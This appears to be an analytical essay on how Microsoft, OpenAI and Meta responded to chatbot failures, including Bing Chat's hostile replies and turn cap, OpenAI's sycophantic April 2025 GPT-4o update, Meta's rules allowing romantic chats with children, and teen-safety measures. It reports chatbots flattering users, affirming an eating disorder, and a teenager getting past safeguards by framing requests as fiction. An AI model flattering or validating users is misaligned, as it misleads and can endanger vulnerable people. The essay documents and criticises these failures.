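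Nadella's remark is good evidence of why Microsoft was in a hurry, but it doesn't show what he knew. The Decoder argues that Microsoft had tested the chatbot, so it must have known about its faults. But a company can run a test and fail to read the results, as the customer service representative's reply suggests. Proving that Microsoft launched the preview despite knowing about the faults would require evidence that the people who approved it had heard about the hostile replies and expected them to continue.

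The most likely explanation on present evidence is that some Microsoft staff knew the chatbot could turn nasty but believed they had reduced the problem enough for a limited preview. They do not seem to have expected people to talk to a search engine for two hours, or its tone to deteriorate when they did. In its post of 15 February, Microsoft admitted that it had not fully envisioned people using chat for social entertainment. It would have had little reason to write that if it had planned for long conversations or meant to study them.

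Semafor's reporter also thought that executives could be forgiven for missing a few forum posts, but that Tay alone should have taught them to expect trouble from a chatbot that users were bound to provoke. This is fair, but Microsoft could have expected some kind of trouble without foreseeing that it would need to limit the number of turns.

### What Microsoft's April document says was planned

Microsoft set out its precautions in *The new Bing* (2023), a document on its approach to responsible AI. The surviving text dates from after the cap. Its cover gives April 2023 as the last update, and Microsoft refers in the text to GPT-4's public release in March.

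The document credits planning mainly for the way Microsoft widened access. Microsoft calls incremental release a core part of how it moves technology out of the laboratory, and says a waiting list let it discover how people used and misused Bing before a broader release. Microsoft was already calling the release a limited preview on 15 February, before the cap, which supports this claim. It also required users to sign in with a Microsoft account and excluded children's accounts, although the document does not date those decisions.

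Microsoft describes the limit on turns differently. It says it imposed the limit after learning "during the preview period" that very long sessions could produce repetitive or unhelpful replies, or replies in the wrong tone, a problem it calls "conversational drift". This is the best documentary evidence against a planned cap, because a company trying to look well prepared might have listed the cap among its original safeguards.

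Even the phased release was not a full staged plan. Microsoft gave no dates for later phases, no user numbers for each phase and no level of harm that would delay the next. OpenAI's stages for releasing GPT-2 were clearer by August 2019 than Microsoft's were in April 2023.

The preview more closely resembles feedback-driven probing. Microsoft was collecting ratings, issuing daily updates and telling testers that it could not improve the product "solely in the lab". It said this on 15 February, before the cap, though eight days after launch. Altman wrote around the same time that it was critical to show such tools to the world "while still somewhat broken", but he ran OpenAI and was not explaining why Microsoft allowed unlimited conversations.

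No public record from before 7 February shows that anyone at Microsoft had considered how long a conversation should be and decided to find out from users during the preview. The company was surprised by what it learned. The cap was therefore responsive patching, though it came during a limited release that Microsoft had set up partly to uncover such surprises.

The document also describes a system that weakens Scott's claim about the laboratory. Microsoft's experts wrote templates for conversations that might lead to harmful content, and a conversational program used these templates to talk to Bing as a user would. GPT-4 then labelled the transcripts, following guidelines that staff had refined until its labels largely agreed with people's. A company can use such a system to run thousands of long conversations without waiting for the public to have them.

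It is unclear whether Microsoft could have used it this way before the launch. Brad Smith, the company's president, wrote that its teams had built "bespoke measurement pipelines" while studying the technology before release, so something similar probably existed. But the templates reflected harms that the experts had already thought of, so the program would not have tested for a chatbot declaring its love in the second hour of a conversation unless someone had anticipated it. The document does not give the length of the simulated conversations, which would be the most useful number for judging whether Microsoft should have found the problem earlier.

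An earlier version of the document would also help, and "last updated" implies that there was one. A version from launch week without the passage on conversational drift would confirm that Microsoft added the passage later, while one that included it would seriously weaken the case for responsive patching.

### The Indian test of GPT-4

In June 2024 the New York Times reported that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India in 2022, in a new version of Bing, before a safety board had approved the model. In a letter to Altman that August, Senator Warren's office (2024) wrote that Microsoft first denied that the test had taken place, then reversed its position after a former OpenAI employee's account and pressure from the press.

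The New Yorker returned to the subject in April 2026, in an investigation of Altman by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, who interviewed more than 100 people. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026) summarises their findings. OpenAI and Microsoft had set up a joint board to review AI systems before release. Microsoft tested GPT-4 in Bing in India without the board's clearance, reportedly against OpenAI's advice, and users did not know they were trying it.

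Madhyamam places Microsoft's confirmation after the New Yorker article. This cannot be right, because the senator's letter had described the reversal 20 months earlier. The order matters because a company looks better if it corrects itself within weeks of a newspaper report than if it maintains a false denial for almost two years.

*OpenAI #16*, a post by the blogger thezvi, quotes the New Yorker's account of how OpenAI's board learned of an incident in India. An employee took the director Tasha McCauley aside as she was leaving a board meeting and asked whether she knew about "the breach". Altman had briefed the directors for many hours without mentioning it. Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, said the incident was "kind of completely ignored".

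How badly this reflects on Altman depends on what he knew at the time. The New Yorker says he had neglected to mention the test, which implies that he knew about it. Madhyamam's summary says that nobody had told OpenAI's leadership, in which case he could not have mentioned it. Microsoft's admission that the test took place is firmer evidence than either account, since the company had previously denied it.

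Microsoft tested Bing Chat in one country, India, before previewing it in 169. A first stage like this protects people only if somebody approves it, monitors it and passes on the results before the next stage begins. Microsoft skipped the approval in India, and complaints reached a representative who did not recognise the product. The company later described its release as incremental and deliberate, although it had recently failed to follow that procedure. Outsiders who read such a description in any company's documents need to ask for evidence that staff followed it.

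The denial is also a reason to trust Microsoft's other unsworn statements about Sydney less. In February 2023 the company said that the Indian tests had used "earlier models". This was probably true of most of the period since 2020, and an early version of GPT-4 is arguably an earlier model too. But readers would naturally have concluded that India had seen nothing like the new Bing, when some users there had been using the same family of model by late 2022. Frank Shaw, the spokesman who later denied the test, may not have known about it. If so, his denial was an honest mistake and further evidence that information about the test was not widely shared inside Microsoft.

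### Testimony in Musk v. Altman

Several people who had overseen OpenAI or worked on safety there testified in May 2026 at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI. Musk accused the company of abandoning its charitable mission to enrich insiders. He owns a competitor, xAI, and his lawyers chose witnesses who would help his case, but those witnesses testified under oath.

Helen Toner, a former director, testified by video that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media. She was used to the board not being informed, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026). McCauley gave similar recorded testimony, saying that the directors had "real doubts" about whether they could trust what Altman told them and that his behaviour had led to repeated crises, according to Piedmont Exedra, a local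 news site that followed the trial. Both women had voted to dismiss Altman in November 2023 and lost their seats when he returned, so they had reason to justify the dismissal. But their accounts agree with each other and with the story of McCauley hearing about India from an employee.

Rosie Campbell, who had worked on AI safety at OpenAI, told the jury that the company had become less focused on research and more on commercial products during her years there. In 2024 it dissolved her team, which prepared for the risks of more advanced AI. She doubted that OpenAI could fulfil its mission without such work. On cross-examination she accepted that developing commercial AI takes enormous computing power, such as Microsoft supplied, but she did not accept that the mission necessarily required it. Her evidence is relevant to how a company's priorities can shift towards shipping products, but most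 of the changes she described came after Microsoft had capped Bing Chat conversations.

The Indian test, in which Microsoft released a model without clearance, is easy to confuse with a separate allegation about what Altman told OpenAI's board. According to a New Yorker investigation recounted in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy* (2026), Altman told the board in late 2022 that a safety panel had approved features in a forthcoming model. Toner asked for the documents and found that the panel had not approved the most controversial features.

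The other incident came up at the trial. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that Altman had told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to bypass the safety board. She answered "no" when asked whether he had been telling the truth, according to *Under Threat of Perjury* (Dupré, 2026). Musk's lawyers made a similar allegation about a later model, GPT-4 Turbo. They asked their paid expert, David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, to assume that it was true. Schizer said that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe.

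His point applies equally to India. Skipping a review is a failure of discipline even if the model turns out to be harmless, because nobody could have known that beforehand, and the next model may be more dangerous. The GPT-4 test seems to have done only minor harm, leaving some users insulted and misinformed, and the missing clearance does not show that the model was dangerous.

The jury sided with OpenAI because Musk had filed his lawsuit too late, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The verdict therefore does not show whether the testimony about safety reviews was true.

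The later evidence changes the explanation for the cap less than it might seem to. It makes carelessness before the launch more believable and weakens Microsoft's public account of its testing. But it doesn't show that the joint board would have caught the problem if Microsoft had waited for clearance, since a board reviewing a model for dangerous capabilities might have approved a chatbot that was only sullen. It also doesn't show that GPT-4 wrote the replies to Gupta, or that anyone who approved the February preview had seen them.

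The evidence that could settle the matter is probably in Microsoft's files rather than OpenAI's. Microsoft's testers would have recorded how many turns their trial conversations lasted before 7 February and what happened in the longest ones. Company messages should show why Microsoft was considering a restart button on 15 February but had decided on a five-turn limit by 17 February, and whether the front-page coverage in the New York Times influenced that decision.

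## GPT-4o in April 2025: a flattering update withdrawn within days

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that caused it to flatter users, and began withdrawing the update three days later. Within a week OpenAI had disclosed that it released the update despite a warning from some of its testers, who were uneasy about the new version. It is still not known whether the people who approved Bing Chat's release received a warning.

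### How ratings can reward flattery

Sycophancy in a chatbot means agreeing with users and praising them even when they are wrong or about to hurt themselves. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on the episode says sycophantic models tailor their answers to quirks in the people who judge them, so that the answers look better without being better. One user mockingly asked the updated GPT-4o whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and it replied that the idea had potential (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, New York Times). Another user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations, and ChatGPT supplied lines celebrating hunger, according to a Bloomberg report quoted in DeepLearning.AI's *The User Is Always… a Genius!*

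OpenAI gives different weights to the reward signals it uses in training, and a simplified example with invented numbers shows how user ratings can lead a model towards flattery. Suppose one signal measures the quality of an answer and another predicts whether users will give it a thumbs-up. An honest answer scores 0.8 for quality and 0.6 for approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If quality counts for 80% of the total, the honest answer scores higher, by 0.76 to 0.66. If the two signals count equally, the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.75 to 0.70, and training makes that kind of answer more likely. This happens whenever approval counts for more than 40% of the total, even if nobody at the company wants flattery.

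Ratings also come too early to capture some kinds of harm. A user who likes a piece of bad advice may give it a thumbs-up immediately, and is unlikely to change the rating after following the advice.

### From release to rollback

OpenAI rolled the update out on Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April. Altman announced on X that it had "improved both intelligence and personality" (Neowin, 2025). The update reached ChatGPT users but not developers using the API. Complaints began right away. OpenAI edited the system prompt on Sunday night and began the rollback on Monday. It published its first explanation on Tuesday 29 April and a longer one on Friday 2 May.

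The rollback restored a version from late March that staff called GG. OpenAI told users that this version was more balanced. But Altman had written on X that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI did not restore an earlier version because that would have lost GG's gains in maths, science and coding.

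Unlike Microsoft, which imposed a five-turn cap, OpenAI restricted its model less than its chief executive's description of the problem warranted. The previous version was ready to use, and removing the rest of the flattery would have meant losing improvements the company wanted to keep.

### OpenAI's two explanations

OpenAI said in its 29 April post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. It did not mention any doubts among its testers. Willison (2025) called the post "relatively thin" but was delighted with the second post, which he compared to a good engineering report on a service failure.

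In the second post, OpenAI said the update had combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial when tested separately. One was an added reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations sometimes made the flattery worse, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly. The company called this an early assessment and did not describe the primary signal or say how the signals were weighted, so outsiders cannot check the explanation.

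The two posts don't make clear whether the April update was the first to use ratings. In the first, OpenAI said it generally used thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to teach its models, while in the second it said the update had introduced an additional signal of this kind. The update may therefore have given ratings more influence rather than using them for the first time. OpenAI had certainly been judging updates by their popularity for months. In August 2024, VentureBeat reported, it described a new version of GPT-4o simply as one that its experiments and feedback showed users "tend to prefer".

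OpenAI also reviewed the checks that had failed to stop the update. Its offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared questions before release, generally looked good. In the A/B test, the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. None of the tests required for a launch tracked sycophancy, although OpenAI's published rules for its models, the Model Spec, already discouraged it and staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o "for a while". OpenAI was also researching emotional reliance on chatbots, but this work was not yet part of the launch process. The safety tests that could block a launch concentrated on malicious users rather than ordinary users who enjoy flattery.

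The only warning came from expert testers, some of whom said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had to decide whether these subjective impressions justified holding back an update with good results. It launched the update because users had responded well, and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

### What employees told the New York Times

Hill and Valentino-DeVries interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some with the company's approval and others anonymously because they feared losing their jobs. Their account agrees with OpenAI's on the main point, that good figures outweighed the testers' doubts, but it describes the doubts more specifically and adds a commercial measure to the figures.

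| Point | OpenAI's account | Hill and Valentino-DeVries's account | Their source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result of the A/B test | Users seemed to like the update | Users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back daily | Four unnamed employees |
| Testers' impression | The model felt slightly off | It felt off | An unnamed member of the testing team |
| Whether testers identified sycophancy | Not explicitly, in hands-on testing | The team opened a channel on Slack, a messaging service, to discuss it | Three unnamed employees |
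| Cause of the flattery | Several changes combined, including a signal from ratings | Too much weight on exchanges that users had liked | No source given |
| Version restored | More balanced | Also sycophantic | Altman's post on X |

The April update began as many candidates, each trained slightly differently. OpenAI picked the few that scored best for intelligence and safety, then gave them to some users. Staff called the most successful version HH. The Model Behavior team, which tested its manner, found that it too often prolonged conversations and validated users in exaggerated terms.

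The accounts differ most over whether anyone had named sycophancy as the problem. Both could be accurate if the team discussed it on Slack but did not record it as a finding of the formal tests. Hill and Valentino-DeVries mention the Slack channel before the launch decision in their account, but they do not say when the team opened it. The date of the channel's first message would be more useful than further interviews, because members of Model Behavior have an interest in being remembered as right and OpenAI has an interest in making the warning sound vague.

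Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that in early 2023 OpenAI had hired an audience measurement company to track how often people used ChatGPT, which some colleagues found controversial. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, confirmed that in March 2025 Altman and other leaders were getting emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as nobody else had and was revealing the mysteries of the universe. Altman asked staff to look into it. The emails predated HH, so they were evidence that earlier versions already had a problem.

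Hannah Wong, a spokesperson for OpenAI, told the newspaper that the company paid attention to whether users came back "because that shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to". She described the aim as helping users to thrive. Her answer supports the claim that return visits mattered to OpenAI in general, but only the four unnamed employees link them to the choice of HH.

### What the A/B test measured

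The A/B test was an experiment on users, but it does not prove that OpenAI was releasing models to learn where the limits should go, because a company doing that has to look for failures. OpenAI says its A/B tests record thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between two answers, and patterns of use. These measure approval and popularity, so a flattered user who gave a thumbs-up and returned the next day would have counted as a success. OpenAI admitted that these measures did not show in enough detail how the model was performing on sycophancy.

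OpenAI had also used user ratings to help train the new version, and then user reactions to help decide whether to release it. If training had taught the model to win approval at the expense of honesty, the model would tend to score well on a test of approval, and the test could not reveal the mistake. The expert testers were valuable because they judged the model by another standard.

Return visits have a similar weakness. In autumn 2024, OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people who used it daily for a month. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may not have caused this, because lonely people may turn to a chatbot more often. Either way, a rise in daily visits can come from people who are doing badly as well as from people who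 find the product useful.

Even a test that looked for serious harm could easily have missed it in a small group. After August 2025, OpenAI estimated from a sample of conversations that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. In a hypothetical test group of 10,000 people, that would be seven people. If an update raised the rate by half, the expected number would be ten or eleven, but even at the original rate, chance would produce ten or more about one time in six. Among the 500 million people using ChatGPT each week in April 2025, the same increase would affect another 175,000.

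The A/B test is still evidence of intent, because companies measure what they want to know before launching. OpenAI measured whether people liked the update and, if the four employees are right, whether it brought them back. That is good evidence of a commercial motive for the release, but it does not show that anyone chose HH because it flattered people.

### What plaintiffs and states allege

*Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (Tech Justice Law, 2026), from a lawsuit over a user's suicide, alleges that OpenAI designed GPT-4o to hold sycophantic conversations that would keep users hooked. Eight state attorneys general sued the company separately on 14 October 2026. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the states treat the sycophancy of some models as evidence that OpenAI was manipulating users to increase engagement and build dependency.

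These are allegations, and their confident tone does not mean that the state has inside knowledge. In the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed in June, the state claims personal knowledge only of the defendants' public statements and makes every other allegation "upon information and belief". PPC Land reports that Florida quotes OpenAI's April 2025 statement about the update. In that statement, OpenAI attributed the flattery to a mistake in how it used feedback, so the quotation shows that the model was sycophantic but not that the company intended it to be.

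Responding to the eight states, OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said that no system is perfect and pointed to parental controls, reminders to take breaks and protections for younger users, according to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026). The comments Mint quotes do not address why OpenAI released the April update.

A subpoena may produce better evidence than the complaints. New York's attorney general served one on OpenAI on 12 June 2026 for a coalition of 42 states, according to *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* (Harvey, 2026). It demands records on sycophancy and on how the company keeps users engaged. If the states obtain the A/B results for HH and managers' messages about them, they could see whether anyone connected the rise in return visits with the flattery.

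### An overruled warning

OpenAI rolled the update back because of how it behaved in public, and nothing suggests that the rollback was planned. Altman is unlikely to have praised the new personality on Friday if he expected to withdraw it on Monday. OpenAI also hadn't asked users to help it find out how much flattery was too much. Responsive patching is therefore the closest of the three accounts, but it requires the failure to have been unexpected, and staff had given some warning.

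How much the warning weakens the verdict depends on what testers reported. If they said only that the model felt slightly off, the particular fault could still have surprised the managers who approved the launch. If they said that the model was sycophantic, then OpenAI knowingly released a faulty model without planning to limit or study the fault, which fits none of the three accounts. On present evidence, the managers knew that some testers were uneasy, may have known why, and did not expect the problem to be serious enough to force a withdrawal.

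Such a warning looks clearer in hindsight than it did at the time. It would help to know how often the Model Behavior team had objected to earlier updates that then caused no trouble. Managers had some reason to discount its objections if it had objected to half of them, but overruling it was much more reckless if it rarely objected.

The lack of a sycophancy test is harder to excuse. OpenAI already had a written rule against sycophancy, so it needed only a way to check new versions against that rule, not public feedback on where to set the limit. Such a test was feasible, since Anthropic had developed one in 2022. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI was already working on its own test, and mainly concluded from the episode that it needed to finish sooner.

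OpenAI's admission that it overruled its testers deserves considerable trust because it made the company look careless and gives plaintiffs a statement to quote. OpenAI could also have left it out, as it did in its first post three days earlier.

### Which promises OpenAI kept

In its second post, OpenAI promised to consider blocking a launch over a model's personality or other behaviour, even when A/B test results were good. It said it would add sycophancy to its pre-release tests, give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes let volunteers try an update early. It also promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

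OpenAI has since announced at least some of its smaller changes. An entry of 22 January 2026 in its *Model Release Notes* describes an edit to the system prompt that made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational. The company also described a change to GPT-5.5 Instant's style a few weeks after that model's release in May 2026, and then announced another, according to 9to5Mac's *OpenAI just updated how ChatGPT’s most-used model works again, details here*. But the January entry lists only improvements, although OpenAI had promised to disclose limitations too.

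Outsiders cannot easily tell whether concerns about a model's behaviour can now stop OpenAI from launching it. The best proof would be OpenAI holding back an update because its testers objected, even though users liked it in an A/B test. Rules alone are weak evidence. In August 2026 OpenAI revised the Model Spec to clarify how its models should handle false or unsupported premises, and accepting a user's false premise is a common form of sycophancy. But the Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy when OpenAI released HH in April 2025.

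Later models seem to have improved. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking. In October, Common Sense Media, a group that reviews technology for families, compared the two models with the help of Stanford psychiatrists. It found that GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems and gave more specific advice, but failed to notice harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. Wong replied that OpenAI had made its safeguards in long conversations more reliable. Researchers at MIT also found that GPT-5 responded significantly better in simulated mental health crises, though it still did less well when users described feeling addicted to chatbots.

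Both tests focused on people in distress, so a model could do well on them and still overpraise a business plan or a poem, which is closer to what users mocked in April. The weakness in long conversations also matters, because agreement that looks harmless in one reply can reinforce a false belief when the model repeats it for weeks.

Some users disliked the improvement and complained that GPT-5 was colder. In October 2025 Altman wrote that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues", and the company gave users a choice of personalities, including a friendly one. OpenAI had promised such a choice in its first post after the rollback, to give people more control. The choice could also let them bring back some of the warmth.

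Commercial pressure also continued. That month Turley declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the safer chatbot was not connecting with users, according to four employees with access to the company's Slack. His message linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

OpenAI kept offering GPT-4o itself until February 2026. An earlier attempt to remove it had failed because users protested. They protested again when the company set 13 February as the retirement date, partly because they found the newer GPT-5.2 colder. Fortune (2026) reported that 0.1% of ChatGPT's users still chose GPT-4o every day, and estimated this to be about 100,000 people.

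## Chatbots and teenagers at Meta and OpenAI, 2025 to 2026

On 14 August 2025, Reuters reported that internal rules at Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, allowed the company's chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children, and a scandal followed. OpenAI's written rules, by contrast, had already discouraged the flattery that it withdrew in April 2025.

The document, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", defined in more than 200 pages what staff and contractors should accept when building and training the chatbots, according to the Reuters report carried in Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*. The standards allowed a chatbot to describe a child's body as attractive, with one example involving an eight-year-old, but not to describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering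 staff and its chief ethicist had approved the standards, which included a caveat that they did not necessarily describe ideal answers.

Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. It removed the passages on flirting and romantic role-play with children after Reuters asked about them that month. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, called the passages erroneous and said they contradicted company policies against sexualising children. He admitted that Meta had enforced those policies inconsistently. Meta left in place other passages that Reuters had questioned and declined to share the revised version.

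Stone's explanation is possible. A large company can have policies that contradict each other, and people who approve 200 pages may not read every example. But these passages separated acceptable descriptions of children from unacceptable ones, so somebody had thought about where the limit should be. A chatbot that flirted with a child under these standards was doing what they allowed. Meta retreated in response to exposure, as a company does in responsive patching, but it was not correcting a fault it had failed to foresee, and it was probably surprised only that outsiders had read the rules.

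In a letter to Meta, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey complained that the company had not revised the rules until the Reuters report made them public. Meta acted slightly earlier, when it received the reporter's questions, but it already had other reasons to act. Markey had written to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, about the company's chatbots in September 2023, and the Wall Street Journal had reported that the chatbots flirted with teenagers.

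Meta's later restrictions went much further than deleting a few passages. Within weeks it was training its chatbots not to discuss self-harm or romance with teenagers, as The Decoder reported in *Meta updates its AI chatbots to block conversations with teens about self-harm* (2025). It also limited teenagers to a selection of its AI characters, which are chatbots with invented personalities. In January 2026, days before a trial in New Mexico, it announced that it would suspend teenagers' access to all the characters until it had a new version with parental controls. Microsoft, by contrast, had started with a strict cap on Bing Chat and then loosened it.

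New Mexico's attorney general sued Meta in December 2023, alleging that it failed to protect children from sexual exploitation on its platforms. Internal messages that the state filed in the case, made public in January 2026, show child-safety staff objecting in early 2024 to romantic AI companions that portrayed minors or were available to them. The state alleges that Zuckerberg overrode such advice and opposed letting parents turn the characters off. Meta replied that the state had chosen its documents selectively, and that even those showed that Zuckerberg wanted to keep explicit chatbots away from younger users.

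Staff wrote the messages more than a year before the scandal, although the state's lawyers certainly chose ones that helped their case. If the messages mean what the state says, Meta heard the objection, rejected it, and reversed that decision only when the rules became public. Nothing in the filings described here suggests that Meta was testing limits and adjusting them in response to feedback.

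### The Raine lawsuit

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI in August. According to *ChatGPT Mentioned Suicide to a Teenager 1,275 Times*, a newsletter article by Orlins, a public defender sympathetic to the family, one of their claims is that OpenAI took self-harm off its published list of content that ChatGPT was not allowed to engage with in February 2025. They also allege that Adam's use then grew to a few hundred chats a day in April, up from a few dozen in January, and that the share about self-harm rose tenfold.

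OpenAI publishes dated versions of its Model Spec, so the change to the list is easy to check, but its effect is much harder to establish. The figures describe one person, whose distress may have been growing for other reasons, and OpenAI also updated the model during those months. Even after a subject is taken off a list of banned content, another rule may still require the chatbot to treat it with care. But if the family is right that the change weakened ChatGPT's safeguards, OpenAI's later limits on self-harm partly restored protections it had deliberately relaxed.

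The complaint also alleges that OpenAI's monitoring flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, and that the conversations continued. If so, OpenAI could detect the danger months before it offered parents any alert, but had no arrangement for acting on what it detected.

OpenAI replied in November 2025 that Adam had broken its terms of service, which barred him from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent. It said that ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources more than 100 times, and that he had got around its safeguards by claiming to be "building a character" for a story. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the response disturbing.

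### Stricter for teenagers, looser for adults

OpenAI announced its main plan for teenagers on 16 September 2025, about three weeks after the lawsuit. *Building towards age prediction* (2025) describes a system the company was developing to estimate whether a user was under 18. Under-18s would automatically get a version of ChatGPT that blocked graphic sexual content and might involve the police in rare cases of acute distress.

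In his own post that day, Altman wrote that chatbots for teenagers should not flirt or produce content about suicide, but that adults should have as much freedom as possible short of causing harm, according to *ChatGPT, ebeveyn denetimlerini devreye aldı*, an article by the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber. OpenAI had therefore said in advance that it planned to tighten ChatGPT's restrictions for teenagers and loosen them for adults.

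OpenAI introduced parental controls at the end of the month. They reduced graphic content, romantic and sexual role-play, dangerous viral challenges and extreme beauty ideals on teenagers' accounts. Parents could block ChatGPT at certain hours and turn off image generation, and OpenAI promised to alert them to signs that their child intended self-harm. TRT Haber reports that OpenAI linked these steps to pressure over child safety.

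In an October 2025 post, Altman wrote that OpenAI had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" out of caution about mental health, which had made it less useful to many people who had no such problems. He said OpenAI had since mitigated the serious mental health issues and could now relax most of these limits, and that it would allow erotica for verified adults in December.

Altman's explanation of the restriction was unusually direct for a chief executive, but he gave it while announcing the restriction's removal, when it suited him to present it as a temporary precaution. His explanation also covers adults, whose access the age-prediction plan was meant to leave largely unchanged. This suggests that OpenAI at first restricted everyone because it could not yet reliably identify vulnerable users or children.

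OpenAI missed the December date. Age prediction began in January 2026, but the adult content still did not appear, and press reports in March said the company had shelved it indefinitely. Since a system for separating adults from children was already running, OpenAI must have had another reason for holding the content back, perhaps doubts about the system's accuracy or about the product itself.

The rules for teenagers became stricter still in December 2025, when OpenAI added a section on 13- to 17-year-olds to the Model Spec. According to Fox News' *OpenAI tightens AI rules for teens but concerns remain*, the models had to avoid immersive romantic role-play, take extra care with body image and eating, and not help teenagers hide risky behaviour from their carers. These limits applied even if the user presented a request as fiction, history or education.

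The rule on fiction blocks the workaround that OpenAI had described a month earlier in its answer to the Raines' lawsuit. This is the closest match between a known failure and a later restriction in ChatGPT's rules for teenagers. The match does not prove that the lawsuit caused the rule. People had been using invented stories to get round ChatGPT's refusals since its first weeks, and attorneys general from 42 states had recently urged technology companies to protect children better. But it is hard to argue that OpenAI was still discovering the problem in late 2025.

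In July 2026, OpenAI began alerting parents with linked accounts when it deactivated their child's account over violent threats or acts, according to OpenAI's *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026). A month later, it collected its protections into a version called ChatGPT for Teens. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) announced safeguards on self-harm, violence, eating disorders, dangerous activities and sexual content. ChatGPT was not to use romantic language with teenagers, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it had feelings. OpenAI also added alerts about eating disorders, and study tools meant to discourage pupils from simply asking for the answer.

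OpenAI presented the launch as building on its parental controls, its rules for under-18s and age prediction. Those measures did come first, but almost any series of additions can look planned when a company lists them afterwards. The evidence of planning is stronger for age prediction than for the rest, since OpenAI described it four months before it began.

### Testing the teen version

On launch day, Robbie Torney and Jenny Radesky of Common Sense Media welcomed the idea of a separate version for minors but asked how reliably and quickly the alerts would reach parents. They warned in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* that alerts that often fail could give parents a false sense of safety.

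Common Sense Media had already tested ChatGPT in July and early August, so it could repeat its prompts after the launch. It published the results on 7 October 2026 in *ChatGPT for Teens*, which drew on more than 4,000 prompts and rated the product an unacceptable risk for under-18s.

For the main test of alerts, researchers created more than a dozen new accounts with teenage ages and linked each to a parent's account. They then posed as four invented teenagers in a crisis over suicide, self-harm or an eating disorder, in conversations lasting from under five minutes to an hour. No parent's account received an alert, although the researchers made the danger explicit from the first few exchanges of every conversation.

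OpenAI objected that a parent's and a teenager's accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts work. OpenAI added this requirement to its help pages only after reviewing a draft of the report. Common Sense Media then found that some of its accounts had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer, and it stood by its interpretation.

The objection matters more if fewer accounts had been linked for long enough. Suppose the system sends an alert in a third of such conversations. If 14 accounts were eligible, the chance of seeing no alerts at all would be about 0.3%. If only six were, it would be about 9%, which is low but could be chance. The test is therefore good evidence that alerts are unreliable in a first crisis conversation, but weak evidence that they never come.

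Alerts did arrive on two accounts that the researchers used for weeks. Before the launch, they sent 990 prompts from one account, and psychiatrists had judged that 541 of these called for crisis resources. The parent received two alerts, one three hours and the other three days after the first serious disclosure. After the launch, the researchers sent 450 prompts from a second account, including 251 that called for crisis resources, and the parent received two alerts, both within an hour. Common Sense Media concluded that alerts seem to depend more on a history of worrying conversations than on how serious any one of them is.

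OpenAI may have made the system slow to react partly because people check its findings. Engadget's *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* quotes Lauren Jonas, who heads OpenAI's work on youth and families, as saying that full-time employees reviewed all flagged content before OpenAI told a parent, and that it aimed to do so within an hour. The Cyberbullying Research Center cites OpenAI's October 2025 estimate that more than 1.2 million users a week discussed suicide. If a reviewer could assess 500 of them a week, OpenAI would need 2,400 reviewers. Alerts concern only teenagers with linked accounts, so the real task is smaller, but OpenAI would still have a reason to wait for repeated signs before passing a case to staff.

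The stricter version seems to have become less protective in one respect. The researchers compared replies to 201 prompts that psychiatrists had marked as needing a crisis response. According to Engadget, the share that included a hotline number fell from 33% before the launch to 23% afterwards, and the share that referred the teenager to a particular kind of professional fell from 68% to 58%. The share that advised talking to a trusted adult rose from 87% to 94%. Replies also became about half as long, which may partly explain the declines. Common Sense Media acknowledges that OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds, so the teen settings may not be the cause.

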